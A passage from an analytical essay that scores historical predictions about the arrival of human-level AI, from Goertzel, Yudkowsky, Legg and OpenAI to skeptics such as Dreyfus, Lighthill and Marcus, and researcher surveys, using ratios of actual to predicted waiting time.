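Most of these claims are void under the rule that a conditional claim counts only if its condition is met. Investors didn't pay for Webmind's remaining team to finish its engine, and Novamente never got the kind of money its founder, Ben Goertzel, wanted. When Dambrot (2011) interviewed him for *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, Goertzel was leading Novamente, the open-source AGI project OpenCog and a bioinformatics firm, and was also chief technology officer of a drug company. It would be unfair to score him as if he had spent those years running the programme he had described.

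But if a grader stops there, somebody who gave six dates in eight years has no misses. The condition was also too vague to test, because "proper funding" doesn't specify an amount. Goertzel's later company SingularityNET raised about $36 million in December 2017 by selling digital tokens. If that counts as proper funding, the six-year period in the 2006 plan would have ended in 2023 without an AGI. If it doesn't count, because the company also had to build a marketplace for AI services, the claim is still void.

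Webmind, where Goertzel had money, is better evidence of what he could do with it. He said that real machine intelligence took longer than he had projected, even while he could hire the people he wanted. A potential investor in Novamente could reasonably have expected a similar delay and added several years to the plan.

The funding condition also changes what a listener should have concluded in 2006. Suppose Goertzel had a 20 percent chance of being funded, a 60 percent chance of succeeding within six years if he was, and almost no chance if he wasn't. His overall chance of success would then have been about 12 percent. Someone who heard only "six years" would have thought his prediction was much stronger than it was.

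### The Singularity Institute

Goertzel's dates moved later as he worked, but Eliezer Yudkowsky's moved earlier. In a 1996 essay included in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Yudkowsky, then 17, calculated that the Singularity would come in 2021. He extrapolated the hardware trend and assumed that machines would speed it up by improving their own hardware. *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described a hoped-for future in which an institute would begin testing an AI in July 2007.

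On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). It proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would begin less intelligent than people but could redesign itself repeatedly, using each improved version to make the next, until it was far more intelligent than they were. He announced the plan to a mailing list with a target date of 2010 if work started soon. In the plan itself, he wrote that 2005 would be better but was "not the most likely date".

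Yudkowsky chose 2010 as his target because he feared that somebody would develop nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, and use it in a war that could kill everyone. He wanted a superintelligence to exist first. The year was therefore a deadline, and it would be a mistake to count it as a forecast. He made the same distinction elsewhere, writing that he had a "target date" and didn't "project" one, and that he would have a reasonable chance of meeting 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year.

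Over the following year, the target became more like a forecast. In May 2000, Yudkowsky announced a design in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived". The Singularity Institute opened in July, and he decided that a private team could do what he had previously thought would take a whole industry. On the mailing list in January 2001, a reader complained of having been told 2035, then 2025 and now 2008. Yudkowsky replied that the range still ran to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late. The main reason he gave for the change, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. Another reader, Samantha Atkins, asked to see the project, funding and staffing plans.

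The institute's best-known forecast dates from the same year. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, quotes its prediction that the AI would exceed human intelligence "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". In the original passage, the institute added that this was "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels".

The plan had called for one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen people once a major sponsor appeared. The institute stayed near the bottom of that range. According to *SIAI—An Examination*, a review of the institute's accounts, the grants the institute paid in 2002, 2003 and 2004 went to Yudkowsky for AI-related work. The institute also began developing a programming language called Flare, which, according to its documentation, would include concepts that had "never been seen before". Yudkowsky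 wrote a long design paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing. The paper divided a mind into five levels, from bottom to top: computer code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on these designs. He admits that he only skimmed some of them and chose his examples to show Yudkowsky's forecasting at its worst. But the institute never claimed to have a working seed AI, and the language models of the 2020s came from training large networks on data, a method not derived from Flare.

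Yudkowsky also changed his mind about whether to build a superintelligence. He came to think that making one safe was much harder than he had supposed and had to come first. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described the institute as a leader "in studying the impact" of advanced AI since 2000, and that sentence did not mention the original aim of building it. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's turn towards mathematical research on safe AI to 2013.

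A strict grader might call the 2001 forecast void because of the funding condition and the change of aim. But the forecast's range was wide enough to allow for some delay in finding money, and the institute presented the forecast as a best guess about its own work. If we score it on those terms, the ratios are above 3.5 and 2.7 for the central dates of 2008 and 2010, and above 1.3 for the last year of the range.

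Unlike Good, Yudkowsky indicated how sure he was. He said his real guess was about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened this range until an arrival outside it no longer seemed very likely. AGI did not arrive by 2020, which therefore counts against his confidence as well as his date. His 1996 calculation did better, with a ratio above 1.2. He made it before he had a design of his own, and believing in that design made his forecast worse.

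Yudkowsky was 21 in January 2001, and he later told readers on his website to treat anything he had written by the end of that year as the work of "a different person". That is a good reason not to attribute the old opinion to him now, but the prediction still belongs in the record of what insiders said, because nobody in 2001 could have known he would disown it.

### Adaptive AI, Numenta and the artificial brains

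Peter Voss founded Adaptive AI in 2001 to build a single system that would learn continuously from its surroundings. In April 2001, Goertzel repeated Voss's explanation for why so few people were making progress. According to Voss, 80 percent of people in AI didn't want to work on general intelligence. Of those who did, journals and funding bodies pushed 80 percent into other work, and 80 percent of the remainder had the wrong basic ideas. That leaves 0.8 percent of the field, and Voss thought nearly all of them lacked the money to carry out their ideas.

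The percentages were rhetorical, but the argument gave a small company a reason to expect success where large laboratories had failed. The company could also treat others' failures as weak evidence about its own chances, since they had supposedly been doing something else. Voss's breakdown contains no date, so it can't be scored. His company's technology was used commercially in SmartAction, a service that answered customers' telephone calls, and he later started another firm to pursue AGI.

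In his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, Jeff Hawkins, known for the Palm handheld computer, argued that the brain's entire cortex runs one basic procedure, which stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. He co-founded Numenta in 2005, and the company tried to turn this idea into software. Its products included a program that monitored computer servers for unusual behaviour, which is a sensible use for a system that makes predictions but is far from AGI.

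Hawkins was confident about the method but did not expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion. In 2008 he told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that if the Singularity meant machines designing ever more intelligent machines in a short time, it would never happen, because intelligence depends on experience and training as well as brain size. Anyone collecting predictions who treats the arrival of intelligent machines and the Singularity as one event would therefore record his view of one of them incorrectly.

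In the mid-1990s, at the ATR laboratory in Japan, Hugo de Garis published a paper whose title included his target, a "billion neuron artificial brain by 2001". His method was to generate small networks of simulated neurons at random, test them on special hardware, copy the best with small changes and repeat. People would then connect thousands of finished networks to form a brain, which he hoped would control a robot kitten. The hardware could handle about 75 million neurons, less than a tenth of the target. De Garis moved the project to Starlab, a research company in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001.

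De Garis's hardware prediction was about size, and a machine with a billion simulated neurons might still do nothing intelligent. Goertzel made much the same criticism in 2001, when he wrote that the project had no well-articulated account of how the hardware would produce real intelligence. De Garis missed his date for the hardware, but that is little evidence about his date for AGI. He expected machines vastly more intelligent than people later in the twenty-first century, so that prediction is still open.

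At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in ten years". He meant a detailed computer simulation of the brain's cells and connections, based on measurements from real tissue. A working simulation of a whole human brain might well be an AGI. But his claim belongs on a separate list from the AGI claims, because engineers could build an AGI without simulating a brain, and a simulation could be accurate in many details and still fail to think.

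Markram's claim is useful for comparison because his project was funded. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two research programmes each due to receive about €1 billion over ten years. The next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising its aims and management, and Markram lost control of it in 2015. That year his own team published a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, and the ratio for his claim is above 1.7. Its final cost was well below €1 billion, but it still had hundreds of millions of euros, so lack of funds can't be the main reason for a miss of this size.

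### Shane Legg's distribution

Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and then written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. At the end of 2009 he was a researcher at University College London, a year before he co-founded DeepMind. In his annual review of his own predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". This time he gave a probability distribution. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the mean was 2028 because he thought there was a fair chance AGI would arrive in the 2030s. He put 90 percent of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

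Legg began with computing power, as Moravec had. He predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10 to the power 18 operations per second by 2020. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was the first machine to do so on the standard test, in 2022, only about two years later than he predicted. Legg concluded that hardware would soon stop being the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

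Legg looked to neuroscience for the algorithms. Experiments suggested that the brain learns partly by reinforcement, adjusting its behaviour when a reward is larger or smaller than it had predicted, and computer scientists already knew how to program something similar. He called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack". He did not expect neuroscientists to explain it soon, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce networks powerful enough to take its place in an AGI. It is debatable whether the networks of 2019 could do that. But he correctly predicted which kind of research would advance fastest, and did so three years before deep learning began to overtake other methods.

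Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, did not think any of this justified so much confidence. He wrote that if people with similar knowledge would give very different dates, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could put 90 percent on an 18-year window. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had roughly similar estimates, but he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". He dismissed Tenenbaum's field as unlikely to help.

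Shulman had the stronger argument in that exchange, and Legg may have accepted it. In a 2011 interview with Kruel, Legg gave AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, provided that no war or other disaster intervened. If his 2009 range left out 5 percent at each end, he had then been 95 percent sure of AGI by 2036. Two years later, he was only 90 percent sure of it by 2050. His central date had hardly moved, but he now allowed for a much later arrival.

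At the end of 2011, Legg described his distribution as log-normal (a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates), with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. Those two dates are enough to calculate the probability he gave to AGI by any year. If the logarithm of the wait has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the curve peaks at e^(μ − σ²) years and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2) years, so the mean divided by the peak is e^(1.5σ²). Counting from the end of 2011, the peak is 14 years away and the mean 17, which makes σ about 0.36 and the median wait about 16 years. The chance of AGI by the end of 2026 is then about 43 percent.

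If nobody accepts that AGI has arrived by then, Legg's Brier score for that date will be about 0.19, slightly better than if he had said 50 percent. A skeptic who gave AGI no chance by 2026 would score better still, but would have received the worst possible score if AGI had arrived in 2025. Legg's forecast would have scored moderately well in either case.

Legg's original date has held up better than any other in this group. In 1999 he predicted a wait of 26 years, to 2025, and 27 had passed by 2026. If OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counts as an AGI, the ratio of his actual to predicted wait is 1.04. Otherwise it is higher. Legg had also predicted in 2009 that "sceptics will deny that it's happened when it does", which was a fair guess about the argument to come but would also help to protect him if he were wrong. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"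 by 2028* reports that his current forecast for 2028 is for a machine that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform, and that he expects the full range of human ability three to six years later.

People who repeated Legg's forecast misreported it almost immediately. In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, Al Fin (2009) turned its peak and mean into a range, "around the year 2025 to 2028". Al Fin also wrote that Legg expected computers with 10^18 operations per second to be "commonplace" by 2020, but Legg had been writing about the fastest machine in the world.

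The deadline for Legg's other 2011 forecast has already passed. He expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned from data. By the end of 2019 researchers had only separate programs for each of these abilities. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, appeared in May 2022. It doesn't quite qualify because it couldn't process sound, but if a grader overlooks that, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 1.3.

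### OpenAI's first four years

OpenAI had much more money than Webmind or the Singularity Institute, and its founders were more careful about dates. The founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, announced the organisation in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. According to the announcement, AI's surprising history made it "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach".

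Altman came closer to giving a date in his December 2017 essay *The Merge*. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year when humans and machines would merge, or when machines would overtake humans, and that most guesses seemed to be "between 2025 and 2075". He was reporting other people's guesses, not making a timeline claim of his own.

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but the charter doesn't forecast when anyone will reach that point. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's odds, the kind of estimate its founders had avoided giving publicly about their own work.

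That November, Sutskever told a conference that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress in the field and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". He based this partly on OpenAI's finding that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Like Moravec's trend, this measured hardware and money, and Sutskever had to judge for himself how much ability they would produce. He didn't say how near "near term" was, and a "serious possibility" could mean 10 percent or 40. The statement was a reasonable warning in 2018, but no later date could settle whether it was true, because the absence of AGI a few years later would not have proved him wrong, even though its arrival would have made him look far-sighted.

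In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Brockman told the Financial Times that OpenAI would spend the money within five years, and possibly much faster, and that it aimed to build a computer that could run an AI model the size of a human brain. Like de Garis, he was predicting a machine's size rather than its abilities. Even the size is hard to check, because researchers have no agreed way to compare the connections in an artificial network with those in a brain, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in 2023.

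## Predictions by skeptics and cautious researchers

Many people doubted the insiders' dates before those dates arrived. Graders can score the skeptics' claims about dates and impossibility by the rules already given for "not before" and "never". To score a claim that a method will fail, graders also have to know which method the skeptic meant. This is often unclear, because critics who started by describing the faults of one program tended to end by making claims about the limits of all programs.

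### Machine translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked full-time on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s. By 1960 he had concluded that good translation without human help was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes his argument at length. In his example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He called the idea of giving the computer an encyclopedia "utterly chimerical" because, he argued, the facts people know are in a sense infinite.

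Bar-Hillel was right about the near future. Five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research in roughly a decade. An advisory committee found in 1966, as Muehlhauser recounts, that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the government cancelled its funding. But Bar-Hillel was wrong about "altogether". The language models of the early 2020s can handle his toy box example, and they don't do it by searching a list of facts, as he assumed a computer would have to. Training on huge amounts of text adjusts the numbers in the network until words such as "toy box" change how it processes "pen".

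Bar-Hillel also wrote that he did not believe machines would ever translate consistently well unless they could learn, in a sophisticated sense of the word. That was an excellent forecast, since today's good translation systems all learned from examples. He was less accurate about timing. In 1959 he passed on what he considered the best estimate, that a reliable machine for reading print was five years away. Kurzweil unveiled one that read ordinary books aloud in 1976, so it took 17 years, 3.4 times as long as predicted.

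Mortimer Taube, who ran an information-retrieval company, made a more sweeping argument in his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense*. He reasoned that computers follow formal rules and that meaning is not formal, so machines could neither translate nor think. He gave no date. His claim about translation has failed, but his claim about thinking can't be settled while people disagree about what thinking is. Computers still follow formal rules, but Taube overlooked the possibility that those rules could be for adjusting a network, without anyone having to write formal rules for meaning.

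### Dreyfus's report

According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked there. RAND wanted him to evaluate its AI research, which Newell and Simon led. Dreyfus gave a talk there in August 1964, and RAND issued his report in December 1965. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold because they had been encouraged by their early success in distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt.

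He thought that work on games, problem solving and translation had followed the same course, with quick success on easy cases and then stagnation. By 1959, for example, Herbert Gelernter had a program that proved simple theorems in geometry. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so by 1963.

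Dreyfus argued that progress had stagnated because programs did not do three things that people do. One is noticing what matters without checking everything. In one of Newell and Simon's own transcripts, a chess player begins by saying he notices an undefended rook, and Dreyfus thought the player could not have found it by examining every piece in turn.

People also separate the essential from the incidental. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw designed a program to plan logic proofs, but they themselves sorted its twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones. In Dreyfus's view, they had done the part that needed insight before the programming began. Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean pressed up against me or a mile away, depending on who is talking and where, and listeners interpret it only as precisely as they need to.

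Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four groups and forecast how far digital computers would get with each.

| Activity | Examples | Forecast in 1965 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | Word-by-word dictionaries | Programmable | Right |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Programmable | Right |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent | Wrong |
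| Informal activity | Everyday language, riddles, distorted patterns | Out of reach | Wrong for language and images, open for daily life as a whole |

Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules has held up well for language and perception. Lenat's staff spent decades entering into Cyc the kind of background knowledge that Dreyfus thought nobody could list, and Cyc never learned to read for itself. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's analysis astoundingly prescient and say he was often right for the right reasons. They think people in 1965 still had good grounds to find it implausible, since he was an outsider contradicting the experts. Chess is an exception, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with the methods Dreyfus distrusted. It searched about 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that people had written and tuned.

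Dreyfus's forecast about digital computers in general has failed. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including a brain, but he thought this was impractical because nobody knew the equations for a brain and solving them would take far too long. But researchers could instead simulate a network much simpler than a brain, as Rosenblatt had already done in the 1950s with his perceptron on an ordinary IBM computer.

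Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that efficient machines for translation and pattern recognition might need parts that "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That description fits the artificial neurons in a language model well. Dreyfus insisted that such machines could not be digital computers, yet today's leading language models all run on digital chips.

Dreyfus was right about the kind of processing, but his mistake about hardware was a serious flaw in his forecast. He wrote that nobody could then do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that the long-run hope lay in "non-digital automata". A government that took his advice would have waited for hardware that turned out to be unnecessary. He later took neural networks more seriously. In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described them as a rival school that modeled intelligence on learning,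 while the symbolic school modeled it on problem solving.

Dreyfus never claimed that AGI was impossible. In the preface to *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger quotes him as saying there was no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were enough like ours. Dreyfus gave no date for AGI, so his claim has no waiting ratio.

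The most detailed reply to Dreyfus came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused him of holding machines to a superhuman standard. Dreyfus had argued that a computer betting on horses would have to ignore some facts that might matter, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod, and would therefore sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that any person will sometimes do worse than some other person. He also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times their capacity could do. The second objection was better, because later progress depended heavily on capacity.

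In a book published the next year, Papert and Minsky, two prominent insiders, were as wrong about neural networks as Dreyfus was about digital computers. They proved that simple networks could not compute certain things, but they also gave their intuitive judgement that extending the work to networks with more layers would be "sterile". Funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites, and many-layered networks later produced most of the progress of the 2010s and 2020s.

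### The chess game of 1967

Dreyfus wrote in his report that no chess program could "play even amateur chess". Soon afterwards Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, produced a decent one called MacHack. In its first tournament it drew one game and lost four, which gave it a provisional rating of 1239, the level of a weak club player, according to *MacHack Attack*. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack while Simon watched, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his sentence about amateur chess as its only comment.

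Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. He was right about the wording, which is in the present tense, and he wrote the sentence before MacHack had played anyone. It therefore doesn't belong on a list of failed forecasts. Even the fact is debatable, though, because his own report quotes a description of two games by a 1957 IBM program as "passable amateur games".

Papert saw that Dreyfus still had a problem. If MacHack was a significant development, Dreyfus was wrong that significant developments in such games required a new kind of computer. If it was not significant, because it couldn't beat a champion, the boundary Dreyfus had called "near" lay beyond what most people can do.

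Dreyfus made a clearer forecast in his 1972 book. He wrote that MacHack, having lost all its tournament games for two years, seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", and that this was just what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. The forecast failed, and Newborn (2020), in *The Laughing is Over*, gives much of the credit for chess programs' later improvement to the annual computer tournaments that began in 1970 and ran for a quarter of a century.

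The number of move sequences a program has to examine explains both the slow start and the eventual success of computer chess. Papert took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a draughts position and 30 in a chess position. Looking six moves ahead then means examining 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in draughts and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. Dreyfus thought this difference of degree became a difference in kind in practice. That was true with the computers of 1965, but Deep Blue could examine 729 million positions in under four seconds.

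### Levy's bet

David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, made a claim with clearer terms in August 1968, when he bet McCarthy £250 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Michie, Papert and others joined McCarthy's side, and the total rose to £1,250. That October, Michie wrote that machines could already play "at championship level". In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, by 3½ points to 1½. He beat another leading program in 1984, then lost all four games to Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, in December 1989.

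Levy's claim that he would not lose within ten years was true, because he lost after 21. For the researchers who bet against him, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 2.1. The stakes were equal, so Levy must have thought his chance of losing was below 50 percent, and his opponents must have thought it was above. Few other claims from the period let us infer this much about what people believed. But the bet was about chess at Levy's level, and winning it required no opinion about AGI.

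### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to review AI, and published his report in 1973. He approved of automating particular industrial tasks and of using computers to study the nervous system. He doubted the work meant to connect the two, especially work on general-purpose robots. His main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in possibilities that also makes chess hard to search. A program that handles a few toy blocks by trying combinations will have too many to try in a real kitchen.

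Lighthill was right about the methods of his day. Later researchers got around the combinatorial explosion by training networks to choose what to search. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to suggest promising moves and another to judge positions, so it could ignore nearly all other lines of play. This resembles how Dreyfus thought people play chess, but AlphaGo ran on digital computers.

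Lighthill expected AI to split up within 25 years, with its practical side joining engineering and its scientific side joining psychology and the study of the brain. In a televised debate in 1973, he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Nobody had built such a robot by 1998, so he was right over the period he considered, but if he meant that nobody ever would, the claim is still open.

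### Why Searle and Penrose are hard to score

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running the same instructions would not understand Chinese either. He allowed that a computer might do everything a person does and still lack understanding, so the arrival of AGI, however soon, would not contradict him.

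Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from the intuitions around his argument. The first was that philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them would help people design better AI. The second was that researchers who mistook labels such as "red" and "block" in a symbolic program for real understanding would fail. The third was that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one that copied only what the mind does. In 2014 they counted the first two as correct, because the field had moved away from symbolic AI, and said it was too early to judge the third.

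None of the three predictions included a date. The decline of symbolic AI supports the prediction that symbolic programs would fail. It is much weaker evidence that philosophy helped, since better results alone could have persuaded engineers to change methods. The prediction about components now looks doubtful because the best systems run on ordinary chips, although the networks they simulate borrow an idea from the brain.

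In books published in 1989 and 1994, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem by Kurt Gödel to argue for a limit on what computers can do. For any consistent set of formal rules that covers arithmetic, a logician can construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". The rules cannot prove G, so G is true. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that G is true but no program bound by the rules can, so the brain must depend on physics that no computer can reproduce.

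The usual objection is that a mathematician knows G is true only if she knows the rules are consistent, and nobody could know that about rules complicated enough to describe her own brain. Armstrong and colleagues found another weakness in an earlier version, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961. Lucas treats a real computer program as a perfect logical system but allows people to be inconsistent. The only prediction they could extract from his argument was that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI.

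A machine that matched everything mathematicians can do would refute Penrose's claim, but he gave no year by which machines should have failed. The proofs AI produced in 2026 don't strictly refute it, because he allowed that a computer could find proofs within ordinary mathematics. But they make it harder to believe that machines lack whatever mathematicians use to solve hard problems.

### Dated doubts from 2008 to 2018

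Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, gave an unusually late estimate after reading a book by Kurzweil. In his 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that if forced at gunpoint to guess, he would say human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia", with obvious potential for surprises. He was not convinced that the Singularity was near, even if "near" meant before 2300.

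One of Aaronson's reasons was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that probably had to come first. He added that even the greatest mathematicians had been unable to say anything useful about when a famous theorem would be proved. But that is a reason to give no estimate at all. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with positive knowledge that it was far away. He pointed out that five years before powered flight was achieved, it had still looked fifty years off or impossible. This was a good objection, though Yudkowsky's own predicted dates of 2008 and 2010 were just then arriving. Aaronson's claim has not been settled. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

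Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He gave no date, so his prediction is hard to check. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, collected predictions with timeframes in 2016. He asked fellows of the field's main American society when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. No publicly known machine had reached that threshold when the ten years ended in September 2026, so all 80 were right about the first decade, but their predictions about later years can't be judged yet.

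For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford asked prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50 percent chance of existing. Eighteen gave a year, but only Kurzweil, who chose 2029, and Rodney Brooks, who chose 2200, let him attach their names. The average was 2099 and the median 2093. If AGI arrives in 2030, the ratio of actual to predicted time will be 0.16 for the median answer and 0.07 for Brooks. If it arrives in 2060, the ratios will be 0.56 and 0.23. Either way, most of these predictions, many of them from people who were building AI for a living, would have been too late.

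Gary Marcus mostly criticized deep learning as a method. In 2018 he listed ten of its weaknesses, including its need for large amounts of data and its poor handling of cause and effect, and argued that researchers would have to supplement it to reach AGI. That claim is hard to settle because today's systems combine networks with other software, such as programs that run code or check proofs. Marcus can cite this as vindication, but his opponents can credit most of the progress to larger networks and more training. His 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" has held up less well, since ChatGPT appeared that November and progress continued.

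He has also made testable predictions. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. To count as AGI, a machine would have to pass three of five tests. One was to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check, and machines can now do much of this. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which they can't do. Musk never took the bet, but the prediction is still open.

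### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her respondents gave probabilities, unlike those in the 1972 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asked some respondents about this and others about machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the years in which the average curve reached 50 percent.

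| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation should be close, yet they are 69 to 104 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Wording also affected the forecasts for tasks. In 2023, people who named a year for a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

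Most respondents probably had no settled view, so quoting only 2047 makes them sound surer than they were. The survey's threshold is also higher than AGI, because "every task" includes physical work and the machines must be cheaper than people. A respondent could consistently have expected AGI in 2040 and answered 2047.

The surveys also included narrower milestones that can already be checked. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts and found six too early and six too late, with no consistent bias. The 2016 group correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none later, and they had given eight of those nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed,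 though respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. They even predicted that AI would not win at poker until 2027, though a program had beaten top professionals in 2019.

Alexander suspects that people choose a time frame that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. If "about six years" sounds right for a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, people will give that answer in both 2016 and 2022, and only one of the groups can be right. The evidence partly supports him. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if everyone had repeated the same time frame, and not at all if the group had kept its original dates.

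The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 the researchers expected machines to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were less pessimistic. Their median forecast gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.

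In September 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a formally verified proof. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams describes settled a second Millennium problem. The researchers in the 2024 survey had overestimated the wait by a factor of about 17 (the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 0.06). In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

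Those errors don't tell us how wrong the same researchers are about when machines will be able to do every task. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, so a system can practise on millions of problems and learn from each result, but nobody can test a robot nurse that way.

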